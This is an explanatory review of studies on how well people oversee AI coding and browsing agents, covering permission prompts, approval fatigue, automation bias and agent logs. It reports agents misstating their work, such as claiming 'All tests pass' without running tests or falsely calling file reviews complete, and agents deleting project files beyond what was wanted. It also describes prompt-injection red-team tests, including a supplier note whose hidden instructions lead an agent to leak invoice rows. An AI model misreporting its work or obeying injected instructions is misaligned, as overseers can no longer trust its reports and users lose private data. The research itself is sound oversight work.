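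In the March article, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. How auto mode compares with human approval therefore depends on how carefully people review in practice.

Approval rates don't show whether people review requests carefully. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the earlier article and 97% according to the August one, but most prompts concern routine commands. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex. Only a test with seeded failures can distinguish a careful reviewer who has little to refuse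 from a careless one, so the 13.6% figure is better evidence than the 97%.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review. OpenAI reports that sessions using Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. To check that the system wasn't too strict, OpenAI measured how often it accepted requests that users had approved. This is a reasonable test of convenience but would be a poor test of safety, because users may have approved some of those requests without reading them. OpenAI tested safety on separate, partly artificial cases.

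### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic paid for the experiment, built the system that performed best, and published the result in a product announcement. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

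The testers were not working on their own projects, and a wrong approval couldn't delete anything they cared about. A developer responsible for the only copy of a customer database would presumably read more closely. But people also tend to be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't say what their answers were worth. In the subscription example above, where one cancellation in ten is bad, asking the user gains 5c − 9f − k dollars compared with acting unchecked, where c is the share of bad cancellations caught, f is the share of harmless ones refused, and k is the cost of the user's attention. A catch rate of 13.6% adds 68 cents. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the share of all prompts that Claude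 Code users refuse, the false blocks would cost 27 cents. The remaining 41 cents would not cover the 50 cents of attention that each prompt takes. If they refused more than about 7.6% of harmless prompts, asking them would do more harm than good even if their attention were free.

The model's 89% has the same gap, because Anthropic doesn't give its false-block rate in this experiment either. The 0.4% from March was measured on different actions. "Clearly dangerous" commands are also the kind on which an automated reviewer should do best.

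None of this is likely to reverse the result for the people and commands in the study. Even if real users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would catch 41%, less than half of what the model caught. The experiment doesn't establish how people compare with the model on ambiguous overreach, where the model does much worse.

Anthropic also hired two outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British safety company, found that the reviewing model missed 12% of Apollo's artificial attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the model. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. Neither test included a human reviewer. In the second test, any reviewer would have had almost nothing to catch, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models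 with no permission checks at all.

### What happened in real sessions

The August announcement also includes figures from actual use, which need separate treatment because users chose their own mode. From May to June 2026, Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had a higher rate at every level of severity.

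These are real harms in real projects, which the experiment could not include. But the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may have involved live databases more often. More dangerous work would lead to more serious accidents even if manual review were the better check.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total, and the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions, the rates would be about 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that the flagging was that uneven, but Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers that would rule it out.

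Because a model did the grading, it may have missed some of the same harms that the reviewing model let through. Such shared errors would make auto mode look safer than it was.

Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had already written a rule letting some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The case for automated review is much easier to make for these users, because their alternative is no review.

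### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment from the same month, with no company funding. The 113 participants were Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of emails, errands and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

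One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated screening, in which a model had sorted the actions beforehand. The screening let 8 actions run and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group began by writing rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

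| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated screening, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The difference between the first two rows is small for groups of this size, and Yan doesn't report a statistical test. The screening model singled out all 7 bad actions, but users still approved 46% of them. These users had fewer prompts than the first group and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds against 8, but didn't catch more. In this arrangement the person makes the final decision, and the result was much as the table of testers' answers would suggest.

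If the screening model had refused everything it was unsure about, it would have blocked all 7 cases of overreach, but also 3 of the 11 necessary actions, including the airport ride the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action themselves refused only about 6% of the necessary ones. In this experiment, human reviewers missed some overreach but rarely blocked necessary actions. Anthropic's testers may also have blocked few necessary actions, but there is no way to know.

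After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan found that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated screening, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment. Excluding them makes both gaps slightly larger.

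Almost all of this came from participants approving prompts, not from reckless rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 cases of overreach they were asked about. Another 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them. Even for private information, only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", which would have stopped two cases of overreach without interfering with the day's tasks.

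The group that set rules approved 67% of the overreach it saw, while the group that answered every prompt approved 40%. If fatigue explained the difference, the rules group should have approved less, because it had fewer prompts. Part of the explanation is that people who chose "never" for a category didn't see those prompts, so the people who did see them were more permissive. But this can't be the full explanation, because 60% of the overreach went through even when everything the "never" rules blocked is counted. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan says the data can't show what caused the difference.

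All three groups reported feeling highly in control. The rules group felt no less in control than the others, even though its assistant took more unrequested actions. A company therefore could not find out whether its controls worked by asking users how in control they felt.

### Why one catch rate was four times the other

People who approved every action caught 59.6% of the bad ones in Yan's experiment and 13.6% in Anthropic's. Session length explains only a little of this difference. Yan's participants spent a couple of minutes on decisions and had no time to tire, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even when they had just started.

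The wording probably mattered more. Yan described each action in a plain phrase, such as "Read your private messages" or "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", and included any recipient or amount. Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command. They were professionals, which should have helped, but a command that deletes a folder can look much like one that tidies it.

Bad actions were also far more common in Yan's script than in Anthropic's test. They made up 7 of Yan's 18 actions, so anyone paying attention would meet one within the first few prompts and begin to expect more. Participants who had to review every action refused about 27% of requests. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 harmless ones. Real work resembles Anthropic's test much more closely.

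Yan's participants were also prepared for the task in a way that people aren't before an ordinary working day. Before the simulated day began, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, five of which described an assistant doing something its user hadn't asked for. They were then told to make decisions as if they were supervising a new assistant.

The two experiments didn't count quite the same thing, either. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have thought it a good idea. Excluding that call raises the group's catch rate to about 68%. But not every approval was a considered choice. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned a kind of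 action for which the participant had answered "never" beforehand, and participants approved 24 of them.

There are too many differences to tell how much each one contributed. The 60% figure is probably close to what people can do when the request is clear, the session is short and trouble is frequent, and the 14% figure is probably closer to what they do with technical prompts during other work.

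### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In both of those experiments, the system stopped and waited for an answer. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who watch an agent work and step in if they object, which is closer to having a human on the loop. They built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video, each with one dark pattern. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data or a page that makes an optional account look compulsory.

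Tang and colleagues first ran six agents on the sites without an overseer. Operator, the OpenAI agent that bought the $31 eggs, did best. It avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other 5. Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as an objection.

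Averaging the published rates across the sites gives the share of attempts in which people avoided the manipulation:

| Sites | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 where Operator avoided it unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

The largest gain was on the pre-ticked box, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided as overseers. The avoidance rate also rose from 45.5% to 81.8% on a deliberately confusing question about consent, but fell from 40% to 25% on the site that pushed people to register. Tang and colleagues write that overseers were less likely to be manipulated in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. Each rate comes from about 11 people, so one or two people can change it noticeably.

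The overseen agent did better than a person working alone, which is a reason to delegate shopping to it but doesn't show that the overseer made it safer. Testing that requires a comparison with Operator alone, which didn't fall for any of the 16 manipulations because it stopped whenever it was unsure. When a person could tell it to continue, the manipulation succeeded in nearly half of the attempts on the five sites where it had stopped. Treating each stop as final would have prevented this but left five tasks unfinished.

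The comparison is rough because Tang and colleagues give only one result per site for Operator. They also chose Operator because it was the strongest agent, so that the overseers wouldn't just be correcting obvious mistakes. Four of the other agents left the pre-ticked box ticked without asking anyone, and a human overseer might have helped them much more.

Overseers often avoided a manipulation without noticing it. They tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent picked, not at the alternatives.

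Every site in the experiment contained a dark pattern, so no objection could count as a false block, and a participant who skipped every video would have had a perfect score. Stopping early is a good habit if problems are common, but this experiment, like Anthropic's, can't distinguish good judgement from general suspicion.

### What none of the three compared

None of these experiments compared no check, a human check, automated review and both together on the same tasks. Anthropic measured the human and the automated check on the same commands, but the figure for both together was calculated, not measured, and no tester worked alongside the reviewing model. Yan's screening model could not refuse. Tang and colleagues had no automated reviewer apart from the caution built into Operator. Nobody compared a prompt that waits for an answer with a display that a person only watches, and nobody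 weighted the misses by the damage they would have done.

In all three experiments, the agent's behaviour was also fixed in advance. Anthropic's vendor swapped the text of a prompt, Yan wrote a script, and Tang and colleagues played recordings. A refusal therefore had no effect on what the agent tried next, and no arrangement could reduce the number of harmful actions it attempted.

The form of oversight may affect how often an agent takes problematic actions more than it affects whether users stop them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people use four forms of oversight on live websites. Forms built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but users were not comparably better at stopping such an action once it appeared in front of them. An experiment that shows everyone the same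 dangerous prompt would miss most of that benefit.

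## Why overseers approve without checking

Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even before they got tired, so approval fatigue is only part of the explanation. Psychologists who studied pilots and plant operators identified several other causes long before AI agents existed, and recent studies of software developers show signs of most of them. These causes need different remedies, because a break may help a tired reviewer but not one who doesn't know enough to see what is wrong.

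### Many prompts, few real dangers

People pay less attention to something that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Each time users approve a harmless request, they learn that approving is safe. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from agents. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved requests by default. The true shares are probably higher, since few people like to admit to carelessness. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests.

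Users can also stop the prompts from appearing. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Just over half described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A few cases involved both. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

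Zhong and colleagues think people choose automatic approval because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. If so, much of the harm from approval fatigue may come from people turning off the prompts. An experiment that makes every participant answer every prompt would miss this. But the 290 reports can't show how often it happens, because people post about disasters and rarely about the prompt that prevented one.

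Even when a user gets few prompts, almost none of them matter, and that makes it hard to stay attentive. The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" can become just as mechanical.

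The half-hour limit applies most directly to a human on the loop who watches an agent's live browser. A permission prompt at least interrupts the user, as an alarm does, but prompts appear all day and almost all of them are false alarms.

Overseers' attention may fade quickly when nothing goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a "silent" defect that passed the checks in two. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is only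 weak evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues (2026) suggest planting known errors in an agent's everyday output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Bainbridge had warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if somebody raised its failure rate artificially. Telling reviewers right afterwards which errors were planted might prevent that loss of trust.

### Automation bias

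*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

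| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | n/a |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them.

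The abstract of the 1999 paper emphasizes that people did better without the aid. That is true of the events the aid missed, but over all 100 events the aid helped. It is less clear that human supervision improved on the aid's own performance. The aid gave correct instructions for 88 events, so it would have scored 88 acting alone, and the students who supervised it scored 88.7 on average. They responded correctly to 5.6 of the 12 events it got wrong and failed on about 5 of the 88 it got right.

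On average, these students underestimated the machine, thinking it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt it had relieved them of responsibility for the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. They did not do significantly better when they were told that they must verify every instruction, when the word "Verify" appeared next to each one, or when they worked in pairs instead of alone. Explaining both kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but they still missed as many unannounced events. AI products that ask users to double-check the output rely on a remedy that failed in this experiment, although students using a joystick may not behave like developers using an agent.

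People can show automation bias even when they do some checking. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants went beyond the required automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, but they left the defect unfixed in 43 of the 71. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Some participants reran the example supplied with a task or asked the agent to check its own work, but neither check would necessarily have exposed this defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants ran a test that could reveal the defect in only 35 of the 71 cases, and in five of those they misread the result. Many approved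 bad code after a check that could not have found the fault. The overall miss rate of 61% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

### Doing the task and policing it

An agent's user has to get their own work done while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The two jobs compete for attention, and the incentives favour getting the work done, because refusing an action delays the task.

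A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents fits this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. About 64% often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. If carelessness were a general trait, careful code reviewers should have been much more careful about actions too. A more likely reason is that developers want the code and have to answer for it, while an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

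About 65% of the developers interrupted an agent because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This also suggests that developers care less about risky commands than about misunderstandings, though risky commands may simply be rarer.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing an overseer who does not benefit when the output is approved. A company could assign a separate reviewer to high-stakes work, but someone booking a shuttle seat has nobody else to ask, which is one reason automated review is attractive for consumer products.

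Pressure to work fast makes the conflict worse. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 80% used agents to finish tasks faster, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. A practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom admitted to being "more mindless" when in a rush.

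In the experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect. None of these studies compared participants given a deadline with participants given none, so the evidence that time pressure lowers the catch rate is mainly self-reported.

### Loss of skill

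An overseer needs to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and automation can take away the practice that maintains this knowledge. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people recall knowledge less easily the less often they need it. An experienced operator may therefore have become an inexperienced one after a long period of monitoring. That operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

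Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't practical, to practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who oversee AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI.

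More skilled programmers seem to catch more of an agent's mistakes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. People can therefore accept code from an agent without realising that they can't evaluate it.

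The evidence that using AI erodes skill is weaker. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Mitchell and colleagues cite several studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent, and reduced brain connectivity doesn't show that people miss more errors. To measure loss of skill directly, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it.

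### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these causes into a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject. Extended use of AI weakens all three, so people's approvals become less reliable. Developers may then treat those approvals as signs of success and use them to train the next version. A system trained this way could learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer would find it even harder to notice a problem.

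In experiments, Skitka's students missed far more events when they had an aid, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. Neither study measured a lasting decline in skill from months of overseeing agents. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who used AI to do their own work, not people who approved an agent's actions. If the problem is mental fatigue, breaks and rotation could be enough, but they won't restore a lost skill.

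Two results from *Looks Fine to Me* complicate the argument. Participants got better with practice, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three tasks, and several said that learning of a failure had made them check more thoroughly. Ordinary users rarely get such feedback. The experiment also found no link between people's experience with AI agents and the number of defects they fixed, but with 36 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

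The last part of the argument, that bad approvals make the next system harder to oversee, is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop. It is plausible, since they cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But they don't present a case in which an agent's plans became easier to skim because tired people kept approving them. To test this directly, researchers could insert the same failures into the work of successive versions of an agent trained on user approvals, then show that work to fresh reviewers. If the loop exists, reviewers should catch fewer of the failures with each version, even though they are equally rested.

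Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate the results, while people using an agent have to authorise actions as a complicated plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their forecast is reasonable, but only studies that follow the same users over time could confirm it.

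### When approving without reading makes sense

So far, every approval without a careful look has counted as a lapse. It may instead be a sensible use of time. The earlier condition for when asking a person is worthwhile also applies to reading a prompt carefully. Leaving out false blocks, the effort pays only if

p × L × c > k,

where p is again the chance of harm and L the loss, but c is now how much careful reading raises the catch rate and k is the cost of the reader's time.

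Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, each harmful action causes a $1,000 loss, and reading approval prompts carefully raises the catch rate by 80 percentage points. Reading then prevents an average of eight cents of damage per prompt. If it takes 20 seconds and the developer's time is worth $60 an hour, reading costs 33 cents, so the developer does better to approve without reading. If the possible loss is $50,000, reading prevents $4 of damage per prompt and is worth the time.

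A person who reasons like this should save their attention for dangerous requests, and many say they do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked more carefully when the request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Wu and colleagues found that 21% of developers often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let them use the internet or connected tools without it.

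Other findings are harder to explain as good judgement. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. About 70% of developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none, and the gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards to compensate. These findings rely on developers' own accounts of their habits and can't establish cause and effect.

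The confidence ratings in *Looks Fine to Me* also fit poorly with the rational explanation. Someone who knowingly accepts a risk to save time should be unsure whether the result is right, but most participants who missed a defect were confident that their code met the requirements.

Reviewers might catch a smaller share of harmful prompts over time because they are bored, or because they rationally expect fewer of them. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless prompts has reason to think the next one is less likely to be harmful, and so might read it less carefully. Shorter reading times are just as ambiguous, because they could reflect boredom or practice.

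Testing whether attention returns when the stakes rise would be more informative. Researchers could place seeded failures of different severity late in a long session, with the severity visible at a glance, for example from the name of a live customer database. A user who is saving attention for serious failures should catch most of the severe ones and let some trivial ones through. A user who has stopped reading would miss both at similar rates. Researchers could also ask participants beforehand how likely they think a harmful request is and how much harm it would do them, then check whether their choices fit those estimates.

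Those estimates may leave out other people's losses. A developer who approves quickly saves time, but if the agent deletes customer records, the customers may bear most of the damage. Approving without reading can therefore be rational for the developer but do more harm than good overall.

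## What the overseer is shown

Even someone who reads every prompt carefully can judge only what is on the screen. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers readily identified an agent's error when a check failed and a comment on the screen explained the problem. They left most defects unfixed when nothing on the screen flagged them, although they had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only the basics. One regular AI user the researchers interviewed admitted not looking at much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

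An overseer usually sees a permission prompt. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. The rest of this section mostly covers what a prompt should contain and what a user should see when returning to finished work.

### Commands, summaries, logs and independent records

A prompt often shows the exact command the agent wants to run, but not what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "cargo build", a routine command that compiles a program. If the project contains a malicious component, the same command can also read the user's private login key and change their computer's settings. The prompt looks identical either way, so the overseer can't tell the difference by reading it more slowly.

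An agent's own summary is much easier to read, but the agent decides what goes into it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the automatic logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report covered about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a complete report would be as long as the log. But a language model trying to reconstruct the log from the report alone scored only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reports from sessions that developers later had to correct were almost as complete as the others, so an overseer can't use a report's completeness to tell which sessions need correction.

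Some reports described work that the agent had not done. One included the line "All tests pass", but according to the log, the agent had only searched through the test files and never run the tests. Another described changes as uploaded when the agent had never uploaded them. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done.

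*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem under controlled conditions. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, were asked to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within each model's memory. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 622 of those runs, the final report either falsely described the review as complete or didn't disclose the gap. The report would therefore have misled a user in more than half of all runs. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

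*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported. In 679 of the accounts (10.3%), the agent misstated what it had done. An agent may also fail to detect that anything went wrong. In 68% of the file accidents where Zhong and colleagues could establish how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

A full log, which the surrounding software records automatically, avoids selective reporting. But it is long, and the reader has to find the few entries that matter and work out how they relate. It also may not record the effects of each action, so the malicious build would appear as a single ordinary line. Watching the agent live is no easier. In a study by Tang and colleagues, eight of the 22 people who oversaw Operator described switching between its written plan and its browser, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast.

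An independent record, such as a bank statement, shows what changed and is kept by software that the agent doesn't control. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lists every file an agent has created, altered, moved or deleted, whatever command it used. But a list of deleted files doesn't show why the agent deleted them, and a file system doesn't record what happened on a website.

Products often mix these categories. Magentic-UI, for example, displays recorded actions and screenshots alongside text that the agent wrote. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use it to order a pizza, one participant also added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the written log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

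### Three studies of agent logs

That order came from the first of three studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, published in February 2026. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's ordinary display, and they and the agent often got the task wrong. On the hardest task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed, and only three participants noticed.

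The second study tried three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a checklist. The checklist set out the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, such as the family bringing no guests. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked answer and 15 of 23 with the checklist. They also took longest with the checklist, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

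People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a particular risk when people see only a summary of the steps, because "Visit the official site, find the prices, add them up" is a sensible plan even if the agent copied the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong.

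| | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size, g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when the person found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the person missed the error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size here is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. For time, the difference is 41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives 0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate this ratio, so the formula reduces it slightly, to 0.65. The minus sign means that people were faster with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't measure practical importance.

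Participants were slightly more accurate with the new display only because they rejected fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

The confidence result is more worrying. With the ordinary display, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than a correct one (5.0), and their doubts might have led them to check again. With the new display, they were about equally confident in wrong answers (4.8) and correct ones (4.7). One possible reason is that the checklist marked completed requirements with a green tick. The researchers had prepared it by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met also got a tick.

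The samples are small, so these results suggest effects but don't establish them. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized decline to a large improvement, so the study can't show that the display made no difference. The interval for time includes a slight slowdown, and the one for confidence only just excludes zero. The confidence comparison also rests on 11 missed errors per display, several of them from the same people. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Few people would spend four minutes checking an agent's answer at home.

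### When a harmless step completes a forbidden task

Overseers can at least take their time checking finished work, but when they answer a permission prompt they must decide about a single step, which may be harmful only because of what came before it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. A careful reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, but approving it sends the auditor the invoice rows that the user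 wanted to keep private.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The plain version had a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third, a log, also included the user's original instructions and every earlier event in the order they happened. The last version contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect. In the invoice case, volunteers who saw this version read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. They weren't told that this was a violation, so they still had to compare it with the instructions.

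| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
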